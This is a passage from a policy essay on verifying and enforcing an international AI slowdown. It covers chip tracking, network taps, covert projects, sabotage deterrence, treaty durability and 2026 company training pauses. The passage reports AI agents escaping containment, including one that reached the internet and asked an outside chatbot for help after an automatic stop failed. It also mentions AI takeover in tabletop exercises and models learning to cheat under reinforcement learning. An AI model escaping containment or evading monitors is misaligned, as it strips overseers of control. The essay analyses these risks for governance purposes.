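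They would combine several kinds of check, so that a cheat who got past one might still fail at another:

| Check | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and factories | How many advanced chips exist and who first bought them | Companies keep records; joint US-Chinese inspection would be new |
| Sales and trade records | Where the chips went next | In use, with large gaps |
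| Satellite images, permits and power use | Large data centres | In use |
| Visits by inspectors | Whether declared chips are still in place | Possible at once |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Anything that staff know | Possible at once, with uncertain results |
| Devices attached to chips or cables | What the chips are doing | Designs and early prototypes |
| Security features inside chips | What the chips are doing, more precisely | Some exist, but a hostile government could probably defeat them |

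### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, while secret data centres could become harder to find as developers learn to train one model across many separate buildings.

Governments already do some of this tracking. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to identify their customers, certify that the sites where the chips end up are physically secure, and submit chips to an outside laboratory for testing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video inspections of data centres as relatively established. Audits of how much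 computing capacity cloud companies give each customer would be new. Governments can use export controls to test such tools before a treaty depends on them.

So far, smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000 of these. Trade records can identify particular shipments, but ownership is often obscure. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 335 H100s at $40,000 each.

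Large data centres are easier to find. Epoch AI maps American ones from satellite images, building permits and other local records, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need up to 350 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips do the same work with less power, though, and a government could divide them among smaller sites. Public information alone also misses a lot. The worldwide dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), built from public sources, captured only an estimated 10–20% of AI supercomputers. Governments have better satellites and can demand sales records, so they should find a much larger share, but nobody has tested how much larger.

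Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras that would show if anyone removed them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as deployable now but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A count also doesn't show whether a chip is running a model for customers or training a forbidden one.

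### Seeing what the chips are doing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest six largely independent ways governments could eventually check how large numbers of chips are used. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The other three are technical: security features inside the chips, sensors that measure things like power use, and network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. The first three need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

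Inspectors using a network tap need to confirm that a data centre is following the rules without learning its secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes one way to do this. The tap turns the traffic into hashes, short codes that don't reveal the data but would change if anyone altered it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the data centre's operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computer system. The system confirms that the data is genuine, repeats the computation and gives the inspectors an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

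Random checks work well against anyone who has to cheat repeatedly. If one in every 1,000 jobs in a data centre is illicit, inspectors who check 3,000 jobs at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one illicit job. False alarms are a harder problem. If one legitimate job in 10,000 fails its check because of a technical fault, a million checks a day would produce 100 false alarms, and a cheat could hope to pass off a real violation as another fault. The draft therefore calls for the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm until they know its cause.

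A simpler approach is to make forbidden training impractical. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge updates, while answering questions mostly requires sending text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. If a group could send only 10 megabytes per second, it would need about 28 hours to send one update for a model with a trillion one-byte weights. In normal training, chips exchange updates every few seconds. Researchers are developing training methods that need far less communication, so nobody knows how long the limit would work.

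The devices would probably be affordable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data centre's external connections would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price, and taps on its internal connections 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million for the external taps and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones.

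Alexander expects that verification tools could be ready in one or two years, while *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify what happens in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Governments have not yet made that effort. Friedman points out that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on inspections, accurate reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a monitoring device, but only as a schematic design. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

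Until the devices exist, governments could rely on more access instead, such as more inspectors who stay longer and see more. Scher and Thiergart think this could make many agreements verifiable even at short notice. But each country would have to let its rival's officials into its most valuable buildings, which the devices are supposed to avoid.

### How much a hidden project could do

No device can monitor chips that inspectors don't know about. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and companies use about half of them for AI research. A covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the world's total, so the declared researchers have 200 times as much compute.

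Alexander's figure for the same plan, that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, is compatible with the project's estimate, although it seems to leave far more hidden, because the project gives a range. The project estimates with 80% confidence that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute if it started diverting chips a year before the deal and both China and the American inspectors did their work competently.

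| Hidden chips | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Middle estimate, before inspectors find any of them | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the range | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Everything outside the 98.5% | 3 million | 1.5% |

So the 98.5% figure is close to the pessimistic end of the range, while the size of the scenario's covert project is well below the middle. In 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. His estimate is consistent with both figures.

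The project estimates that a covert programme would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, mainly because it would have so little compute. Alexander applies this estimate to a programme with the full 1.5%, but one of the project's researchers cited 500,000 chips when explaining the slow pace. A programme with the full 1.5% would have six times as many chips and would presumably finish sooner, so I trust the estimate more for the smaller programme.

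Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is a reason for caution about even the smaller number. China could declare a believable number of smuggled chips and keep another 500,000 undeclared without contradicting the public evidence. Many of those chips will be old by 2029, and American intelligence agencies may know more than Epoch AI does. But the first declaration is the weakest point in the system, because later inspections can only confirm that the declared chips haven't moved.

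The estimate also depends on when the deal begins. The project's researchers worry much more about covert projects if governments wait until AI systems do most AI research, because a hidden project could then start with those systems. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. Governments may have little time left to start that early, given how much of Anthropic's code Claude already writes.

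### Why better methods weaken limits on chips

Suppose methods improve threefold each year, the rate MIRI estimates, and a covert project with 500,000 chips learns all of them. After two years its chips can do what 4.5 million could do at the start. After five years they can do what more than 100 million could, matching the computing power all the declared researchers had in 2029. In the scenario, without a deal, superintelligence would have arrived only a year after 2029.

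If methods improved only 1.5-fold each year, the same gain would take about 13 years. This calculation is much cruder than the project's, but it shows why Plan A tries to hold back new methods and why its estimate of a decade depends on succeeding at that. Better methods also give inspectors less time to find a covert project.

Ordinary computers would eventually become a problem too. According to Alexander, training one frontier model on consumer devices would take about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could use secretly. The largest successful training run on widely separated machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. But if training became three times more efficient each year, the 5–10% would fall to around 1% in two years. Production of consumer devices is also growing, and Alexander expects it to reach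 about twice its present level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. If it were on course to do so, Plan A would cap production or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

Nobody knows how far AI methods can improve. By one rough estimate, a human brain does about as many calculations per second as a single H100 chip. If AI could be that efficient, even a small covert project would have more than enough chips, and limits on compute would protect people only until somebody worked out how to make AI that efficient.

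A participant in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan argued that if the American and Chinese governments both learned of an extremely efficient method, each could secretly run many superintelligent systems, and neither could check that the other wasn't doing so. The agreement would then last only if both governments feared misalignment enough to hold back without any assurance that the other was doing the same, which takes much more conviction than signing a deal they can verify.

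### Watching the researchers

MIRI's draft restricts research to keep better methods from being developed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce such restrictions and concludes that secret data centres would be the hardest problem. Research needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out about half the methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. MIRI's draft doesn't require owners to declare clusters of eight H100s, since its threshold is 16.

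However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers have to run large experiments to find out which. They would want to use big declared data centres for this, so inspectors could review the code of every training run there and look for methods that nobody had published before the agreement. I think this is one of the most useful checks on Scher's list, because inspectors could catch a secret discovery when it became dangerous, even if they hadn't found the laboratory. It wouldn't work against a project with enough hidden chips to run its own large experiments.

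Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding covert projects. Governments could reward informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10–30% of the money it collects, and offer their families asylum. They could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. No member has used that right, so it isn't evidence that governments would use a similar one for AI.

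The chance that a whistleblower exposes a covert project depends on how many people know about it. Suppose a project employs 200 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 87%. If AI systems do the research and only ten people supervise them, the chance falls to 10% a year. That is still 63% over a decade, but only 18% if better methods let the project finish in two years. A government would also choose those ten for their loyalty, so the real chance might be lower.

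The AI Futures Project is more hopeful. One of its researchers said that by 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no covert project exists, partly because they have better lie detectors. He thinks they would very probably find one of that size even without them, but is less sure. Scher also includes lie detection in his list, and notes that American intelligence agencies use polygraphs on their staff although scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening.

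A ban would also deter some people from doing the research. Scher guesses that if governments made it a crime, total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Companies and universities would probably obey such a law, but a government running a secret programme would exempt its own researchers, and its rival would worry most about that programme.

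### Who could read the records

The network taps that would help catch cheats would also give governments physical access to people's exchanges with AI, and 1a3orn objects to the AI Futures Project's plan on these privacy grounds. Since nearly everything people do would by then involve AI, 1a3orn asks whether such universal oversight has ever been justified, and why this would be the exception.

Plan A's privacy rules would protect only a small share of computing power. Up to 100,000 H100-equivalents could run with zero data retention, meaning nobody stores people's prompts or the answers. Up to 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion with no guarantee. If all three limits were reached, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy and one in a thousand the weaker kind. 1a3orn adds that the plan has elaborate arrangements to stop either country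 from leaving the deal, but none to make either country keep these privacy promises.

A practical reason for the limits is that chips with full privacy leave no records for inspectors to check later, so they could be used to hide forbidden work. A private pool of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be a fifth the size of the scenario's covert project. Kokotajlo would accept a much larger private share, but that would require tools that check how people use a model without keeping what they write.

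Alexander replies that Plan A's rules would apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres, which would have to register and accept inspections. American makers and sellers of controlled medicines such as Xanax already do this, and he says the result is a lot of annoyance rather than a police state. He estimates that chipmaking would go from being regulated about as strictly as the average American industry to about the 95th percentile. People could keep their phones and laptops, which don't contain AI chips. He counts the ban on new open-weight models as a real loss of freedom, and accepts that a less idealistic government might adopt that ban without the measures meant to spread power.

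Alexander also argues that the surveillance that critics fear is already happening. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over posts about gun violence months before the user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided not to. He says Plan A's zero data retention would end this kind of monitoring for consumers.

His reply deals well with the fear that inspectors would search people's homes, but does much less to answer 1a3orn's worry about what governments could read inside the data centres. The Canadian case supports that worry, since governments have a reason to ask for more of people's conversations once somebody can read them. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to discuss when they should report users to the police.

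Better technology could remove part of the problem. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a system that automatically checks business customers' requests. The company sees only an alert's type and severity unless the customer chooses to share more, although it still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in Zero Data Retention for its AI* (2026). The sealed system in the working draft would similarly give foreign inspectors only the information both sides had agreed to disclose.

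But the draft is designed to protect one country's secrets from another, and it gives people little protection from their own government. The data centre's operator keeps the records, and in the draft's worst case, the operator and its government work together. The draft also calls for inspectors to be able to change what the system looks for without installing new equipment, so a system that searches for forbidden AI training could be changed to search for political dissent.

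A strict pause would reduce this danger only partly. Kokotajlo thinks a shutdown is the only one of the plans that could plausibly involve less surveillance than Plan A. But people would still use existing models during a pause, and if those models could do AI research, inspectors would have to make sure nobody used them for it. One check Scher lists is scanning every prompt and answer for forbidden research. He warns that governments could misuse some of the methods he lists for political repression.

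An agreement could list the questions that inspectors may ask and require both governments to approve any change. That would stop either government from quietly widening the search on its own, but the two could still agree to widen it. People would then have to rely on their own country's courts, which give much less protection against the government in China than in the United States.

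## Would violations be punished, and would an agreement last?

Inspectors can only report a violation. Governments have to punish it, even if the punishment hurts them too, and later leaders who never signed the agreement have to be willing to do the same. In the low-danger race game, a developer gains 50 by cheating. If inspectors catch half of all violations and governments punish half of those, a cheat has a one-in-four chance of being punished, so the penalty must exceed 200, twice the value of winning the race, to deter cheating. Doubling either the detection rate or the punishment rate would halve the required penalty.

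### From protests to sabotage

Governments would normally begin with mild penalties. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a country worried by a rival's research could impose tariffs or extra controls, or exclude the rival from the next Olympics. MIRI's draft treaty begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the offending project by other means, as countries have sometimes done to stop nuclear programmes. For example, Israel bombed and destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq kept pursuing nuclear weapons in secret.

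Sanctions take time to work. They might be enough against a small covert project, which would probably need years to become dangerous. But a government that misused its large, declared data centres could finish an intelligence explosion before its rivals had agreed on sanctions, so they would need a much faster way to stop it.

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, proposed a strategy based on sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would secretly damage its training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. Because every government would expect this, none would try. The strategy doesn't need a treaty. The three think the leading countries are already in this position, because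 AI projects are so easy to sabotage.

Deterrence requires both sides to know what would trigger an attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no clear red lines, that rivals see little of each other's work, and that the victim of sabotage may not know who did it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether anyone would believe the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the strategy's proposers admit. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its own agents had escaped in July 2026, so a foreign intelligence agency might well miss a dangerous training run.

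Some critics also call the threat coercive. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that sabotage can be a proportionate defence against a rival seeking complete power, and that governments would come to accept it, as they accepted nuclear deterrence. That argument may justify an attack, but it doesn't help a government decide when to attack. Waiting for certainty may leave it too late to stop the rival, but acting sooner may start a war over a harmless project. Inspections under a treaty would provide much of the missing information.

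### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A makes the threat of punishment part of the agreement. Each country would let the other disable the AI data centres it builds after the deal, an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls mutual assured compute destruction. New American chips would run only while they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The data centres would also be built where the other side's soldiers could reach them, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

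Kokotajlo would use both methods, because a technical switch might have a hidden flaw. If the deal collapsed and Chinese troops advanced on an American data centre, he expects its staff would wreck the chips so that China couldn't use them. That would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles hitting Northern Virginia. He isn't committed to Canada and Mongolia as hosts, and thinks several countries would want the role because it would give them some power over how AI develops.

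The arrangement is meant to make progress reversible. Each country could keep in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, about as much compute as it had before the deal. If the deal failed and both sides destroyed the rest of the compute, they would return roughly to where they started. Vitalik Buterin, whose comments thezvi reproduces, likes that a government using this power would also shut down its own computing. He thinks this concentrates power less than a switch that lets governments cut off their opponents while exempting themselves.

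### How an overhang speeds up a race

Plan A needs this threat because the plan creates an overhang, meaning compute or methods that build up unused during a slowdown. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks the overhang could make the danger worse. He sets out his calculation in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*.

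In Plan A's scenario, the world's AI compute grows about fivefold a year until the end of 2033, and then by about 60% a year. That makes it about 100 times larger by the start of 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. After *n* tenfold increases, it would therefore be 5ⁿ times faster:

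| When the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100× | 5² = 25× | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 5⁴ = 625× | About 14 hours |

Nobody can test the fivefold estimate over such a range, so the 14-hour figure is very uncertain. But even if ten times the compute only doubled the speed, a year would shrink to about 23 days by 2040.

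Forbidden methods would accumulate too, because companies would publish their discoveries and governments would ban the dangerous ones. Anyone who broke the agreement could then start using all of the banned methods almost at once. More companies and countries would also own enough compute for a very fast intelligence explosion. A government that feared that a rival might secretly reach superintelligence within a week would be tempted to try first.

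Davidson points out that the overhang matters less to someone who is very pessimistic. If an intelligence explosion has a 99% chance of killing everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if the risk without Plan A is 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, Plan A could create the danger it is supposed to prevent.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The incentives in "mutual assured compute destruction" are the reverse of those in nuclear deterrence, despite the similar name. Fear of retaliation deters the United States from launching nuclear weapons at Russia. Plan A, however, depends on the injured country being willing to strike. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. The same fear of retaliation would discourage China from enforcing the agreement, and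 the United States could take advantage of that.

In the race game, China's response to a breach would depend heavily on how likely it thought catastrophe was. As before, suppose China would win 20% of races that don't end in catastrophe, and that losing its data centres would reduce its payoff by 30. It would do better to destroy America's data centres than to let the breach pass and race only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 42%. If its economy came to depend more on AI and the loss rose to 60, the threshold would rise to about 67%.

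Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and would grow. He wants it to be huge, because he thinks governments should destroy data centres only to stop something even worse, not over a trade dispute. He also describes a scenario in which the threat fails. After the deal has lasted several years and alignment research has made real progress, a new, strongly pro-AI president lets American companies begin recursive self-improvement. Other governments have doubts but let it go ahead, because they think it will probably be fine and don't want to ruin their economies. Kokotajlo still considers this much better than today's race, because governments would have had years to examine the evidence.

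His reply is reasonable if alignment has improved. But with 100 times the compute, engineers might have two weeks instead of a year to notice and correct a mistake, so the evidence for safety would have to be much stronger than without the overhang.

A strike might also leave China further behind. By 2040 in Plan A, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%, but China has only 8% of the compute in cold storage and the United States has 80%. Destroying all the compute outside cold storage would cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. The United States could also have copied its new models and methods out of the data centres before the strike.

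Moreover, the survivors could quickly rebuild unless governments also destroyed the chip factories and the robots that could build new factories. By then, Davidson says, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to a policy that would destroy whole industries.

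A delay of a few days could make enforcement fail, because the country that broke the deal might by then have flown in troops to defend its data centres or secretly disabled the switches in its chips. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres. A third power would make enforcement harder still. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within American reach and others within China's, so the United States could stop a European project only with Chinese help.

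In a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, 1a3orn points out that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying everyone's chips even if nobody had broken the agreement. An unstable president might also order this on impulse. Nuclear powers have radar stations that can detect a launch, but the warning of an intelligence explosion might come from a panel of experts who often disagree. Their disagreement would make a justified strike less likely and a mistaken one easier to excuse.

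As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would avoid delays from deliberation, but people would be unable to stop an attack triggered by a false alarm. Governments would also have to trust AI systems with weapons before researchers had solved alignment, which Plan A otherwise tries to avoid.

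### Freezing compute or freezing methods

Plan A holds back new methods and lets compute grow. Davidson would instead start by banning new data centres and chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through better methods. If that deal failed, anyone racing to build more advanced AI would have to spend time building more compute before they could go much faster. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, though he sees several advantages in Plan A's approach.

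He thinks much of the danger comes from new kinds of AI rather than from larger versions of familiar ones, because a new design can break the techniques that kept the old one safe. More compute also lets developers use safer designs that are less efficient. Suppose a model that writes out its reasoning needs ten times the compute of one that uses neuralese. At Plan A's early growth rate, developers would have the extra compute in less than a year and a half. Under a freeze, they would have to accept a tenfold slowdown or use neuralese, which they couldn't read.

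Better methods also help covert projects, so Davidson would improve security, favour methods that work only at large scale, and fit software closely to chips that covert projects don't have. A commenter on his Forethought essay objects that methods improve much less predictably than compute. Somebody might suddenly find a far more efficient way for AI to learn, and governments would still have to agree on which research to allow.

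Davidson argues that governments should start by freezing compute because they can change their minds later. If new designs turned out to be hard to align, governments could permit more data centres. It would be very hard to make companies destroy data centres after letting them build thousands. Kokotajlo answers that nobody can uninvent a method. Davidson's order therefore keeps more options open only if methods improve slowly enough for governments to halt progress before somebody makes a dangerous discovery.

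The two approaches also differ in what they offer China. Plan A lets it nearly catch up in both compute and methods, and Davidson fears that if the deal then failed, China could win the race and its leader could become a global dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship. Freezing compute would preserve the American lead but make Beijing less willing to sign. According to the Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026), China similarly resists formal limits on nuclear weapons because it doesn't want to lock itself into an inferior position.

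### How long arms-control agreements have lasted

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first START treaty in 1991, after nine years of intermittent talks. Its successor, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, according to the Quincy Institute. Together, the treaties restrained the two largest nuclear arsenals for about three decades.

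The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in 2021 but did not agree on a successor in that time, according to the Hoover Institution. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, leaving what the Atlantic Council (2026) calls a hollow shell. *Why President Trump Should Put Off the New Nuclear Arms Race* (CNAS, 2025) reports that President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired in February 2026.

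The nuclear agreement with Iran failed much sooner. It took effect in January 2016, and inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. The United States withdrew in May 2018 anyway, because a new president thought it was a bad deal. Good inspections can't keep a government in an agreement it no longer wants. A ten-year agreement on AI would have to last through two or three American presidential elections.

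The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and in its first fifty years only North Korea announced that it was leaving. But the treaty lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, and most other members had little prospect of building any. An AI agreement, by contrast, would require the largest concessions from the two countries with the most to give up.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restrained the strongest countries. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy almost stopped building battleships for more than a decade. Japan then withdrew, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. During the Second World War the United States completed ten new battleships and far more aircraft carriers, which turned out to be more important. An AI agreement that mainly limited chips could similarly become obsolete as methods improved.

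These precedents probably make an AI agreement look easier to enforce than it would be. Russia violated many arms-control agreements, as the Belfer Center notes, but a few extra warheads wouldn't have let it escape American retaliation, whereas a successful breach of an AI agreement might decide the whole contest. Unlike warheads, AI systems can also become more powerful when somebody publishes a better method, and companies sell access to them to millions of customers.

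An AI agreement might be easier to keep in one respect, though. Leaders who believed a superintelligence might turn on its owner would have a reason to hold back even if they suspected the other side of cheating. That reason would weaken as alignment research made progress, unless the two governments agreed on how much progress was enough.

### Would a shutdown or a slowdown hold longer?

Kokotajlo objects to a shutdown mainly because he thinks it probably wouldn't last, and companies would then return to full speed. His team has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average.

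In one game that went badly, the players cut the compute available for AI development without opening up the research. Few people could work with the AI systems, so alignment made little progress over several years. A new administration then "let off the brakes", and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls something similar happening roughly twice. Ten games are weak evidence, especially when the organisers helped design the plan, but a shutdown could plausibly fail this way, because a new president has little reason to continue years of restraint that have produced few results.

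In an online discussion, a supporter of a shutdown replied that Plan A would be almost as hard to achieve as a shutdown. Under Plan A, governments would already have to find the chips, admit inspectors and restrain their companies, so a shutdown would need only two or three more steps. It would also give governments less to argue about, since they wouldn't have to keep deciding how far to raise a limit on AI capability. A supporter of Plan A answered that such agreements often broke down in exercises, so alignment research has to move quickly while an agreement lasts.

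Much depends on how long each plan has to last. Suppose that an agreement has the same chance of collapsing every year:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 25 years | Survives 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 45% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 13% |

A 25-year shutdown with a 2% yearly risk of collapse is about as likely to reach its end as a ten-year slowdown with a 5% yearly risk. Supporters of a shutdown therefore have to show that it would be much more stable from year to year, or that it would do less harm if it failed. Kokotajlo says he would have a strong reason to favour something closer to a shutdown if he became convinced that governments could make agreements that last for decades.

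If governments had also stopped chip production, a failed shutdown would restart the race with roughly the compute they had at the beginning. If Plan A failed and nobody carried out the threat to destroy the new data centres, the race could restart with 100 or 10,000 times as much. But MIRI's draft treaty allows but does not require a cap on chip production. A shutdown without a cap could also build up a large overhang, while leaving researchers with less capable AI systems to help with alignment than they would have under Plan A.

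## Would companies and governments carry out any plan well?

An agreement can last for decades but do little good if the people who run it are careless, overworked or too close to the companies they supervise. A pause needs officials who keep chip registers accurate and are willing to refuse permits to firms they have dealt with for years. Strict openness needs companies that publish bad news about themselves and regulators who read it. Under laissez-faire, executives have to pay for safety work that customers never see. No country has tried any of these plans in full, but in 2026 companies and governments did some of the work that each one requires.

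### When caution cost the companies something

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their training twice in the second half of the year:

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a coming model, Astra, had critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, though the largest planned run stayed on hold |
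| Anthropic, disclosed by 2 September | Two incidents reported in late July | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, announced in late September | An agent in training got onto the internet on 20 September | The affected training run, then all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November to January | No particular incident | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

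Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results by trial and error, which can also teach it to cheat. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the August changes made the company's research much slower and more expensive. A new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI promised not to bill customers for it. If the system flagged a likely serious breach and staff couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to stop the work.

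Less than five weeks later, an agent that was supposed to do a search exercise offline got onto the internet and sent an outside chatbot 18 requests for help. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the automatic stop didn't work, and staff shut the exercise down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet. Plans to pace development rely heavily on safety cases and quick shutdowns, and both failed here at a company that had just had a worse incident.

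OpenAI then reacted more strongly than it had in August. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and that OpenAI has built a control room that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. AI agents that the company had set to attack its own systems found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. So OpenAI was willing to stop, but had trouble carrying out its own procedures.

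Anthropic's record is harder to judge. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this pause lasted several weeks, so it had probably begun before Anthropic made that statement. Outsiders could have checked when it began under total research transparency.

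By late October Anthropic had also decided to delay its next training run from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then, and that its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic kept releasing commercial models in the meantime. But Anthropic had already described the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Ordinary securities law therefore gives the public some assurance that the delay is real, much as supporters of laissez-faire would expect.

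Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Three of the four stops followed an accident, and in every case the company decided when to resume. The stops are fairly good evidence that a leading AI company will stop for a few weeks after an alarming incident, but almost no evidence about a pause that could last decades or about the five years for which Plan A would hold AI at the level of human experts.

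### Safety rules that companies write themselves

OpenAI first published its safety rules for advanced models, the Preparedness Framework, in late 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

The same revision was looser in other respects. OpenAI removed the danger of AI persuasion from the framework and left it to other company policies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk didn't rise. In the race game, this means keeping the option to race if a rival does.

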